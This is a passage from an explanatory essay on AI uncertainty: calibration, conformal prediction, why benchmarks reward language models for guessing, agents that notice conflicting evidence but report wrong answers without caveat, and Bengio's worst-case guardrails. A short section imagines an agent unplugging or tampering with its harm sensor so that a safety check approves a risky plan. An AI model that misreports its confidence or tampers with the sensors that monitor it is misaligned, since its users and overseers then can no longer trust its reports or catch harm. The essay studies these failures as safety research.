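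Joint forecasts matter for decisions too. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes a choice between a fair coin and one that always lands the same way, with heads and tails equally likely. Each coin has a 50% chance of landing heads on the first toss. But someone who wants as many heads as possible should try the unknown coin first, and switch to the fair one if it lands tails. Over ten tosses, this yields 7.25 heads on average, against 5 for tossing only the fair coin. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows that a broad class of decision problems requires accurate joint forecasts.

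One batch of blue rough containers still can't show whether a weight of 0.5 on A was right, because the same explanation governs the whole batch. Testing that weight requires many separate problems, which the Neural Testbed generates. A random neural network produces the data for each problem, the system under test learns from some of it, and the researchers score the system's forecasts for one case at a time and for ten at once. The last two columns below show how much the system's penalty exceeds that of a forecaster who knew the network that generated the data. Lower is better throughout.

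| Method | Calibration error | One case | Ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

An ordinary ensemble was hardly better than a single network, even when scored jointly on ten cases. Adding a fixed random function to each member, much like the fixed part of an epinet, reduced the joint penalty by a quarter. Calibration error alone would have favored the single network. The systems' success at making a series of choices was highly correlated with their scores on ten cases but not significantly with their scores on one. However, the problems had only two input features and came from the same kind of network that the systems used to learn, so misspecification, which causes the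 worst failures, was largely absent.

### Epistemic calibration

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a test that needs only one outcome per case. Take all the cases for which an ensemble's members give the same set of forecasts. The ensemble is epistemically calibrated if the variance of those forecasts equals their average squared distance from the true frequency $r$ in that group. If the forecasts have mean $m$ and variance $v$, the average squared distance is

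$$(r-m)^2 + v$$

This equals $v$ exactly when $r = m$, whatever $v$ is. Suppose half the members of an ensemble forecast 0% heads for a fair coin and half forecast 100%. That ensemble passes the test, and so does one whose members all forecast 50%, so the test can't show whether the members disagree by the right amount. It is stricter than ordinary calibration only because it checks cases with different patterns of forecasts separately, so that errors in one group can't cancel errors in another.

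We can still learn about those errors from the experiments. Bayesian logistic regression, which separates categories with a straight boundary, was almost perfectly calibrated on artificial data that suited it, but did poorly on CIFAR-10. Dropout was among the best methods on CIFAR-10, though that doesn't show that the spread of its predictions is meaningful.

### Tests based on use

Wang and colleagues point out that researchers usually judge estimates of epistemic uncertainty by how useful they are, because nobody can observe the true value. In selective prediction, for example, researchers plot a system's accuracy on the cases it answers against the share it declines. Suppose a system is right about 95% of familiar containers and 50% of blue rough ones, which make up a fifth of the total. Its accuracy is 86% if it answers every case and 95% if it declines the blue rough ones.

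The curve would look the same if blue rough containers burst at random, so it doesn't distinguish ignorance from chance. It also depends only on how the system ranks cases by uncertainty, so dividing every uncertainty by a hundred would leave the curve unchanged. The ranking may be enough for deciding which answers to pass to a person, but deciding whether a 5% risk is acceptable requires accurate numbers.

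Hofman and colleagues compared ways for a system to choose which cases people should label next. On two tabular datasets, choosing by total uncertainty consistently worked better than choosing by epistemic uncertainty alone. One would expect the opposite, since labels can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues suggest that the result may be due to poor estimates rather than a flaw in the principle of choosing by epistemic uncertainty.

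A high score for detecting unfamiliar inputs shows that a network reacts to novelty, which is useful but different from recognising that explanations conflict. For example, explanations A, B and C all agree about a blue smooth container with a new label, even though it looks unfamiliar. They disagree completely about a blue rough container, which combines two familiar features.

Researchers can also test a system's uncertainty by changing the data gradually or suddenly. In a demonstration by Hofman and colleagues, a system learned from a stream of cases that abruptly moved to a new and noisier region. The epistemic part of its uncertainty jumped and then subsided as it learned, while the aleatoric part stayed high. Both parts behaved as they should, but the demonstration covered only one kind of change. Calibration measured before a change may not hold after it, as with the retinal photographs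 from a new type of camera.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee instead of a test. It turns any model's forecasts into sets of possible outcomes that contain the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. In one simple version, the developer takes cases the model has not trained on, looks up the probability it gave to each actual outcome, and finds a threshold that at least 90% of those probabilities reach. For a new case, the set contains every outcome whose probability reaches the threshold.

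The guarantee holds for any model, however bad, as long as new cases come from the same source as the ones used to set the threshold. If the laboratory uses only familiar containers to set it, the threshold is 95%, because the forecasts gave 95% to the actual outcome in about 95% of cases. For a blue rough container, a system that relies on A gives the set "survives". If B is true, that set is wrong 95% of the time, and the guarantee doesn't apply. With the averaged forecast of 50%, neither outcome reaches the threshold, so the set is empty. A developer could at least treat that as a reason to stop.

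Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over cases. If one case in ten is of a rare kind, the sets could miss the right answer in every one of those cases and still reach 90% overall. Hofman and colleagues checked this with images that many people had labelled. On pictures of mouse bone, four conformal methods reached about 90% on average, but only 74% to 79% of individual images met the 90% target. On artificial data, the share was 61% to 64%.

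Prediction sets don't distinguish ignorance from chance. "Bursts or survives" is the right set both for a container known to burst half the time and for one about which the laboratory knows nothing, so a user can't tell from the set whether another experiment would be worth running. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) also points out that a set adds nothing for someone who already knows how the outcomes depend on the features of the case. Few people know that, so the sets can still help in practice.

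## Do language models know what they do not know?

Researchers can ask a language model the same question many times and have it state its confidence, so they have more ways to measure its uncertainty than with an image classifier. The most direct way is to read the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the letters A to D show the model's confidence in each option. In free text, the probabilities are harder to interpret because a model can split them between "It survives" and "It won't burst", which describe the same outcome.

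Researchers can also ask a model how confident it is, or sample several answers to the same question and check whether they agree. Or they can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's internal activity whether the answer will be right.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, is a way to measure agreement that ignores differences in wording:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
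2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second language model can judge this.
3. Work out what share of the answers, or of their total probability, falls into each group.
4. Calculate the entropy of those shares.

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers about a blue smooth container, and all mean that it survives. The entropy of the wordings is 3.3 bits, but the semantic entropy is zero. If six of ten answers about a blue rough container mean that it bursts and four mean that it survives, the semantic entropy is 0.97 bits.

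Used this way, all of these methods measure uncertainty among rival answers. A model that had learned that such containers burst more or less at random would also produce those 0.97 bits. Measuring uncertainty among rival explanations requires asking the model for explanations, for example with "What decides whether a container bursts?", and grouping its replies. Even then, the model's forecasts may not follow from its explanations. It could name colour half the time and surface half the time, and still forecast a 5% risk whenever asked about a blue rough container. The Scientist AI design is intended to avoid this mismatch by calculating forecasts from explanations.

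### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations, or confident falsehoods, to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate the distribution of a large body of text. The paper proves that a model that does this well will make some errors even if the text contains none.

Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take a mixture of true statements and random plausible errors, half of each, and classify a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the share that this classifier gets wrong, the share of errors in what the model writes is at least

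$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. For birthdays, each person has one true date and 364 false ones, so the middle term is tiny. Nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, so nobody can classify birthdays that are missing from the training text. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

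A system can avoid such errors by always answering "I don't know", or by looking up answers in a fixed list of facts and declining all other questions. Later training could therefore teach a model to decline. Kalai and colleagues argue that such training often fails to do this because of how developers grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday at random therefore scores better on average than answering "I don't know", because the guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could score it below an answer containing falsehoods.

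Their remedy is to choose a threshold $t$, state it in the question, and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects to score

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. The table gives the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence. Declining always scores 0.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
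|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues' paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula yields 3. They want to build these penalties into the main benchmarks, because they doubt that extra hallucination tests would help much while every prominent leaderboard still rewards guessing.

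The argument about grading is convincing, but a penalty only discourages answers to which the model assigns a low probability. Suppose a model has learned explanation A, and the threshold is 75%. It assigns a 95% probability to a blue rough container surviving, so it answers "survives", with an expected score of 0.80 by its own estimate. If the laboratory's weights are sound, it will be right half the time and score −1 on average. The birthday example avoids this problem because a model that has never seen a date has no basis for favoring one.

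### Scores on tests that allow "I don't know"

Some benchmarks now score declining to answer above answering wrongly. AA-Omniscience, run by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, is designed to test both factual recall and the recognition of gaps in knowledge (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so declining leaves the score unchanged. This scoring rule corresponds to the 50% threshold in the table above.

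When the AA-Omniscience benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and gets 79% of questions right. That is a large improvement in a year, especially since the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

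These two figures imply that Fable 5.2 gives wrong answers to about 12% of the questions and declines or only partly answers another 9%. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions that a model fails to get right, so Fable 5.2's rate is roughly 12 out of 21, or 57%. Even the best-scoring model therefore gives a wrong answer more often than not when it lacks the right one. Users see a lower proportion of wrong answers, about 13% of its right and wrong answers combined.

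Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably declines most of the questions, is next at 8%. The net score is more informative than the hallucination rate, because a low rate can reflect either good judgement about when to answer or a habit of declining.

The incentives are changing slowly. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 10% of the weight in its main index of model capabilities to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. In November, the company revised its separate Decision Index, adding an option to decline questions in a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine benchmarks that had given no credit for declining (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It varies the wording of that option so that a model can't learn to recognise one phrase.

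The Decision Index's new main score runs from 0 to 100 for each question. Right answers score above 50 and wrong ones below 50, with the exact score depending on the model's confidence. This rewards honest reports of confidence only if the formula is a proper scoring rule.

Many everyday questions, unlike exam questions, have no fixed answer. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. It reported in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026) that many answers were reliable and that no model repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact also found a handful of clear inconsistencies.

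Comparing a chatbot's answers to the same question could reveal an answer that changes from Sunday to Monday, but not an outdated benefit rate that the chatbot gives every day.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Developers can also reward well-calibrated confidence directly. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a right answer and then loses the Brier penalty for its stated confidence $c$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward is

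$$p - \left[p(1-p) + (c-p)^2\right] = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The model does best by stating a confidence $c$ equal to $p$, the probability that its answer is right. Its expected score is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the point for a right answer, the model could avoid every penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

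Training that rewards only right answers does not improve calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI graph showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what models learn when training rewards only the accuracy of their confidence. They tested ten small language models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic, and measured each model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the right option. They then added a probe and a small set of trainable parameters to each model, and trained these to predict that accuracy from the question alone. They held out whole topics for testing.

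When asked before training how likely they were to be right, the models gave answers that had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation on the held-out topics was 0.73, and every model had improved on every set of questions. Part of the gain may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of a verbal report.

Yax and colleagues then asked whether the trained confidence followed accuracy or something else. They compared it with output consistency, which is 1 if a model puts all its probability on one option and 0 if it spreads it evenly:

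$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 M}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's answer and $M$ is the number of options. On most questions that a competent model gets right, both consistency and accuracy are high. When a model reliably picks a wrong option, its consistency is high but its accuracy is low. For example, if it gives 97% to a wrong answer and 1% to each of the other three, its consistency is 0.88 and its accuracy is 0.01.

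On medical questions, the trained confidence of the model Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The model greatly overestimated its chances of being right on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of guessing, though its accuracy on many questions was lower. In arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

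Whether confidence followed accuracy or consistency seems to depend on how close the test questions were to the training questions. The held-out medical topics, such as ophthalmology, differed from the ones used in training. The held-out arithmetic topic, easy multiplication, was close to the harder multiplication and the easy addition and subtraction used in training. When Yax and colleagues tested their arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, confidence followed consistency there too. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency rather than accuracy.

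Confidence began to follow consistency early in training, while its ability to predict accuracy came later and stayed local. With the probe in the middle of the network, confidence still followed consistency, but its link to accuracy largely disappeared.

Yax and colleagues compare the first signal to introspection, since the model draws on its own state. They compare the second to an outside observer who has watched the model answer similar questions and remembers how it did. Such an observer learns little about how the model would do on other kinds of questions, just as someone who learns a person's taste in films learns little about their taste in food.

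### Knowledge or a proxy for it?

The findings of Yax and colleagues suggest that, on unfamiliar topics, language models track how strongly they favour an answer rather than whether they know it. The strength of this preference usually works as a proxy for knowledge because a competent model tends to be right when it is consistent. Other researchers think that models already track what they know, so good training or a good prompt only has to bring it out.

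The best evidence for the more optimistic view comes from a study in which stated confidence outperformed agreement between answers by a larger margin. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked models from two families 100 trivia questions and measured how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5. The confidence that models stated with their answers scored 0.956 and 0.937, while agreement with three additional answers scored 0.765 and 0.790.

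One model gave nine wrong answers, and all three additional answers agreed with four of them. Assuming that the score of 0.956 covers the same nine errors, the model's stated confidence in those four must on average have been lower than its confidence in about 90% of the right answers. If stated confidence had merely reflected agreement, it would have been as high for the four errors as for most right answers. The model's stated confidence therefore contained information that the extra answers did not reveal.

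This is weaker evidence than it seems, because three answers give only a crude measure of consistency. If a model gives an answer 80% of the time, three more attempts will all agree with it about half the time. Its stated confidence could reflect that 80%, and so still measure how strongly it favours the answer. The sample is also so small, with only a handful of errors, that one more or one fewer confident mistake would noticeably change the scores.

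Stated confidence worked well here but was nearly useless in the untrained models of Yax and colleagues, perhaps because those models were small, had to state their confidence before answering, and received the questions as plain text, without the chat format that many of them had learned to expect. Stated confidence is also sensitive to small changes in the prompt. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers again with equivalent prompts, the stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and it crossed a threshold of 80% for between 4% and 9% of the answers.

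Claims about behaviour need separate evidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that models' confidence affects what they do. If so, their confidence meets Rosa's condition that uncertainty must have the effects of uncertainty. But confidence could affect behaviour even if it reflected how strongly a model favours an answer rather than what the model knows.

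Current evidence seems to favor the proxy view for unfamiliar topics. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect its confident errors without an external check, because it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. They note that people's confidence in what they perceive also reflects self-consistency more closely than accuracy. Their experiments tested only small models answering without written reasoning, so larger models may do better.

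The proxy is most needed when a model has learned only one of several rival explanations, but it fails in that case. A model that has learned only explanation A will predict every time that a blue rough container survives. Its answers are highly consistent and have zero semantic entropy, and training it on familiar containers would teach it that its consistent answers are usually right.

### Noticing a conflict and reporting it

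A model working as an agent, with tools such as web search, can find evidence that contradicts what it learned in training. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to such conflicts. They divided humility into three kinds of behaviour: identifying the conflict, trying to resolve it with a new search or calculation, and telling the user if doubt remains.

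In one setting, each question came with two passages that gave contradictory answers. In the other, agents worked on research tasks, and Sun and colleagues selected questions that the underlying model had answered confidently but wrongly without tools. Another language model, GPT-5, read the records of each run and judged whether the agent had noticed a conflict and whether its final answer expressed any uncertainty.

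Performance fell sharply when passages contradicted each other. For example, an agent based on GPT-5 scored 58% when both passages agreed with the right answer and 3% when they conflicted. Only about 3% of its wrong answers included any warning of uncertainty.

An agent can identify conflicts and still not report uncertainty in its final answer. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 90 out of 100 for identifying conflicts on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches. Yet it got about 52 of the 116 selected questions wrong, and none of those wrong final answers acknowledged uncertainty. Across all the agents and tasks, conflicting answers most often first appeared in the first tenth of a run, which left plenty of time to follow up.

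More accurate agents were generally less likely to admit uncertainty when they were wrong. This pattern comes from fewer than twenty combinations of agent and task, some with very few errors. On one question set, Claude Code answered only 11 selected questions and got two wrong. Most benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty, which could explain the pattern, but the experiment did not test this.

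Sun and colleagues also tried adding a short instruction to consider other interpretations of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. The table gives the results on MoNaCo, whose questions require combining information from many documents. The first two numeric columns show how often an agent admitted uncertainty when its answer was wrong.

| Agent | Admitted uncertainty, before | After | Task score, before | After |
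|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (GPT-5) | 1.6% | 60.7% | 30.1% | 23.2% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 13.9% | 60.8% | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| Qwen-Agent (Qwen3.5-9B) | 16.7% | 44.9% | 26.9% | 25.9% |
| ToolOrchestra (Nemotron 8B) | 38.8% | 38.8% | 30.2% | 11.1% |

One instruction greatly increased how often three of the four agents admitted doubt, so these agents could already do so without further training. But the measure counts only wrong answers, so an agent that added a warning to everything it wrote would score 100%. To show that the instruction made agents humbler, we would also need to know how often they expressed doubt about right answers.

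The judgements are approximate. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of three human readers on 70% of the passages about noticing a conflict and 72% of the final answers, while the humans agreed with each other 76% and 85% of the time. The selected research questions also don't guarantee that a conflict arises, because an agent's searches may turn up only support for its original mistake.

### How often evidence changes a hypothesis

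Scientific work is closer to the laboratory's problem, because an agent has to propose explanations and choose tests that distinguish between them. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight fields. Some tasks mainly required the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as simulating a material. In others, it had to identify the metal ions in a solution by adding chemicals and observing the results, or work out a hidden electrical circuit from measurements.

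For a sample of runs, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label each step in the agent's written reasoning as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a change of belief. They then looked for patterns in how the steps connected. In a check of 25 runs, 95.7% of the model's labels matched those of human experts.

| What happened in a run | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
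| It obtained evidence and carried on without using it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis without designing a test of it | 53% |
| It revised a belief because evidence contradicted it | 26% |
| It used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

The models revised their hypotheses after contrary evidence in about a quarter of the runs. In the container example, the typical failure would be to propose that colour determines whether a container bursts when heated, heat a blue rough container, see it burst, and still conclude that colour determines the outcome.

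The 71% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because an agent whose first hypothesis was right had nothing to revise, and an agent following a known procedure may have had no hypothesis at all. Tasks that depend on hypotheses are therefore more informative. On these tasks, agents left evidence unused in 60% of runs, compared with 82% on procedural tasks, but they stated untested hypotheses in 63% of runs. The labels also cover only what an agent wrote down, and a model may take a result into account without mentioning it.

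Ríos-García and colleagues tried to help the agents by starting them partway through a successful earlier run. On procedural tasks, one or two good steps were enough to improve performance. On tasks that required testing hypotheses or planning a chemical synthesis, performance improved only when the agent received almost the entire solution. The choice between two kinds of surrounding software accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the underlying model's reasoning ability.

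They conclude that better software around the models will not fix the problem, and that training has to reward good reasoning as well as correct results. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which are all well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models are much better at scientific tasks, but a higher success rate would not by itself show that they revise their hypotheses more often, since an agent can reach the right answer while ignoring some of its evidence.

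## How should a system act when its explanations disagree?

Reporting a 50% risk doesn't settle what to do with a blue rough container. Suppose a customer asks the laboratory to heat one. The laboratory gains 1 point if the container survives, loses 10 if it bursts, and gets nothing if it refuses the job. If the risk of a burst is $p$, heating earns an average of

$$(1-p) - 10p = 1 - 11p$$

points, so it pays only if the risk is below 1/11, or about 9.1%.

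A laboratory that relies only on its best explanation, A, accepts A's 5% estimate of the risk and heats the container at once, expecting to gain 0.45 points. If the weights on the explanations are sound, it loses 4.5 points on average. A laboratory that averages its explanations estimates the risk at 50% and doesn't heat the container. After one safe test, its estimate falls to 9.5%, which is still slightly too high. After a second safe test, the estimate falls to 5.2%, and the laboratory heats the container for an expected gain of 0.42 points.

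A third policy is to act on the plausible explanation that predicts the worst outcome. The risk is 95% under both B and C, so the laboratory refuses as long as either is plausible. A fourth policy is to put off the decision and either run a test or ask someone who knows more.

If the weights are right and the laboratory has to decide immediately, no policy has a better expected outcome than averaging over the explanations. The other policies matter because the weights may be wrong and the laboratory can often wait.

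### What a test is worth

Suppose customers bring 100 blue rough containers, and the laboratory has a shielded chamber where it can test other blue rough containers without damage. The value of information is how much more the laboratory can expect to earn by getting the information before it decides. Without a test, it refuses all 100 jobs and earns nothing.

A single test would not help the laboratory decide, even though it provides 0.71 bits of information about which explanation is right. The risk stays above 9.1% whether the test container survives or bursts, so the laboratory refuses the jobs either way.

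Both containers survive with a probability of 45%, in which case the laboratory can expect to gain about 42 points from the 100 jobs. A plan to run two tests is therefore worth about 19 points before deducting points for the tests. If the laboratory stops at the first burst, it runs 1.5 tests on average, so the plan breaks even at a deduction of nearly 13 points per test. A system that looked only one test ahead would never start testing.

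Without the chamber, the laboratory could still learn by heating customers' containers. Heating the first one loses 4.5 points on average, but if the first two survive, each later one gains 0.42 points. The gamble is worth taking if there are at least 24 more containers to come. Many learning algorithms accept early losses because they expect to make up for them later, but the laboratory can't do that if the first burst destroys it.

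### Acting on the worst plausible explanation

Bengio argues for a rule that rejects an action if any plausible explanation predicts that it will do major harm. If the correct explanation is among the plausible ones and predicts such harm, this rule always rejects the action, whereas a rule that averages the explanations' predictions might allow it. Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. If the correct member is in the minority, the others can outvote that member's warning, but the most pessimistic member's estimate of the harm is never lower than the correct member's.

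If every conceivable explanation had a veto, the system could do almost nothing. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues therefore define which explanations count. They rank the explanations by weight and keep the one in position $n$ if

$$P(H_n \mid D) \geq \alpha \sum_{m \leq n} P(H_m \mid D)$$

The system keeps an explanation only if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that explanation and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest risk under any explanation it kept.

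After one safe test, A, B and C have weights of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. With $\alpha = 0.2$, B would need a weight of at least 0.2 × 0.99, or about 0.2, so only A remains and the laboratory heats the container. With $\alpha = 0.03$, B needs only about 0.03, so it remains, and the laboratory refuses to heat the container because B gives a risk of 95%. The table compares the decisions under each policy.

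| Safe tests so far | Best explanation | Average | Worst plausible, α = 0.2 | α = 0.03 | α just under 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Heat | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| One | Heat | Refuse | Heat | Refuse | Refuse |
| Two | Heat | Heat | Heat | Heat | Refuse |
| Three | Heat | Heat | Heat | Heat | Heat |

A worst-case rule can be less cautious than averaging. After one safe test, the rule with $\alpha = 0.2$ drops B, while the average still includes B's 4% and comes out just above the limit.

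If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true explanation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true explanation stays in the plausible set however long the system runs. While it remains there, the highest risk estimate in the set for any action the system considers is at least as high as that action's true risk.

This follows from the earlier result that the weight on the truth rarely falls far below its prior. To see why that result holds, suppose A is true and consider 1 divided by its weight, which starts at 1/0.5 = 2. After a test of a blue rough container, there is a 95% chance that the weight is 0.95 and a 5% chance that it is 0.05. The average of the new value is

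$$0.95 \times \frac{1}{0.95} + 0.05 \times \frac{1}{0.05} = 2$$

so on average it hasn't changed. Bengio and colleagues compare this quantity to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 10% chance of ever reaching ten times its starting value, someone could buy the share, wait for that to happen and make a profit on average. So the chance is at most 10%, and a tenfold rise in this price means that the weight on the truth has fallen to a tenth of its prior.

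The laboratory doesn't know which explanation is true, so it has to choose $\alpha$ based on the least likely one it wants protection against. If B is true, $\alpha = 0.03$ gives a guarantee of about 92%, but $\alpha = 0.2$ gives less than 50%. If C is true, $\alpha = 0.2$ gives no guarantee at all. For a 99% guarantee even if C is true, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.001. The laboratory then needs only one more safe test than it would with averaging, because each test is strong evidence. With a much longer list, the truth might have a prior of one in a billion, and $\alpha$ would have to be below one in a hundred billion, which would let any one of many strange explanations block an action.

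The worst-case rule is most useful when the prior is overconfident. Suppose the laboratory had started with weights of 0.96 on A, 0.032 on B and 0.008 on C. The averaged risk would be 8.6%, so a laboratory that averages would heat the first blue rough container without a test. With $\alpha = 0.03$, B would still be in the set, so a laboratory that uses the worst-case rule would refuse.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound for independent observations that doesn't use $\alpha$. The system finds the explanation with the highest product of weight and predicted risk, and uses the risk that explanation predicts. After one safe test, the product is 0.048 for A and 0.038 for B, so the laboratory would use A's 5% and heat the container. The bound is guaranteed only after an unknown number of observations, and only if the data can distinguish all the explanations.

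In practice, a neural network would have to find the plausible explanations, and it could make mistakes. Bengio points out that giving an implausible explanation too much weight only makes the system too cautious, while missing a plausible one can make it confidently wrong about harm. To make such omissions less likely, he suggests having the system consider every theory in the scientific literature, so that it misses only theories that people have missed too.

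### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has its own combination of ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features count. An arm pays an average of one point for each of its features on the list, with random variation of about one point either way. The agent knows the arms' features but not the list. It starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible lists, updates the weights after each payout, and tends to choose arms it expects to pay well.

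If a payout is higher than the best arm's average, the machine explodes and the agent dies. The best arm therefore causes an explosion half the time. An episode lasts up to 25 turns, and a guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated risk of an explosion is above a chosen threshold. If it blocks all ten arms, the episode ends.

Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails. One used the averaged risk, two used the bounds just described, and a "cheating" guardrail used the true list. With low thresholds, neither the cheating guardrail nor the averaging one allowed any deaths. With higher thresholds, the agent died slightly more often under the averaging guardrail than under the cheating one. With a threshold of 10%, even the cheating guardrail allowed a moderately high rate of deaths.

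Those deaths occur because small risks accumulate over many turns. A threshold of 10% permits an arm whose reward is two points below the best arm's. That arm causes an explosion on 2.3% of turns, which gives a 44% chance of death over 25 turns. A threshold of 1% permits only arms at least three points below the best, which lowers the chance of death to about 3% but reduces the agent's reward by another point per turn. Bengio and colleagues note that a 10% risk on every turn would kill the agent in 93% of full episodes, so a threshold that sounds strict for one action may be far too loose for a long series.

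The $\alpha$ rule has a second trade-off. Lowering $\alpha$ can only add explanations to the plausible set, so the guardrail forbids more arms. This protects the agent but leaves it fewer ways to earn points. With equal priors on 1,024 lists, a 90% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ of about one in 10,000. The experiment is easier than most real problems because the true list is always among those the agent considers.

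### Harm and recorded harm

Some explanations disagree about what counts as harm. Suppose the laboratory's system learns about bursts from a sensor. "Harm" could mean that a container bursts or that the sensor records a burst. As long as the sensor works, both interpretations fit the data equally well, so their relative weights don't change. But if the system unplugs the sensor and then heats a red rough container, the risk of harm is 95% under the first interpretation and zero under the second.

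More data may never favour the right interpretation. Bengio and colleagues point out that the data come from the recording process, so if the sensor ever misses a burst, the evidence will favour "recorded harm". The same problem arises if an agent tampers with the sensor.

A system that averaged the two readings and gave "recorded harm" 95% of the weight would put the risk below 5% and could approve the plan. The worst-case rule with $\alpha = 0.03$ would keep the other reading and reject the plan. Bengio and colleagues suggest using this rule to prevent the first instance of tampering, if people also count tampering as harm. Once the sensor has failed, the right reading may lose enough weight that the rule drops it.

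### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

A guardrail can only reject actions that something else proposes. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that chooses its own plans. The agent adds explanations to a set, starting with the one with the highest weight, until the set holds more than a share $\beta$ of the total weight. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across that set. After one safe test, an agent with $\beta = 0.9$ would consider only A and heat the container. With $\beta = 0.98$, it would also consider B and refuse.

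Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it has a mentor, which may be a person or a program known to be safe. At each step, the agent picks one explanation of the world and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their weights. It then estimates how well the mentor would do if both were right. If this estimate exceeds the agent's worst-case estimate of its own performance by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case estimate is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

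Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. For an event $E$, the probability of this is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w}$$

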